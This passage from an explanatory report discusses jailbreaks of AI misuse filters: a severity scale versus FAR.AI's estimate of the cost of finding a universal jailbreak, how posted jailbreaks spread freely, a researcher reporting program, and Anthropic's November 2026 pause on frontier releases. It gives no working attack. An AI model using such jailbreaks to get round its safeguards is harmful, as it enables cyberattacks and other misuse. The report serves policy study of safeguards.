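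The scale accounts for how much harm a jailbreak would allow, while FAR.AI's estimate measures only the cost of finding a universal one. That cost applies only to the first discovery. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it for free and its discoverability score goes up, so a minor concern could become a serious one without any change to the filter.

Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also set up a program for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Such programs matter because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, researchers have lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they find.

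A severity scale is meant to identify the false negatives that matter most, on the assumption that some will occur. It covers only reported jailbreaks, so attackers could be keeping a severe one secret even if every known jailbreak scores low.

### The pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can use an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

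The pause lends some support to the government's concern in June. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic declined at the time to delay a model whose filters it considered its strongest so far. Less than six months later, it decided that its filters weren't yet good enough for the general release of its next models. This suggests that a filter can be too weak for a model even if no one has found a universal jailbreak, though it doesn't make the demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak any more realistic.

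Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement also came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The company's share price rose on the news.

For the public, withholding a new model has the same effect as a filter that blocks everything. Less harmless use is lost than if Anthropic withdrew its existing models, because people can keep using those. The loss grows with the length of the pause and with how much better the new models are.

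Ending the pause will require deciding how effective safeguards must be. FAR.AI's minimum standard doesn't settle this, because FAR.AI says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.
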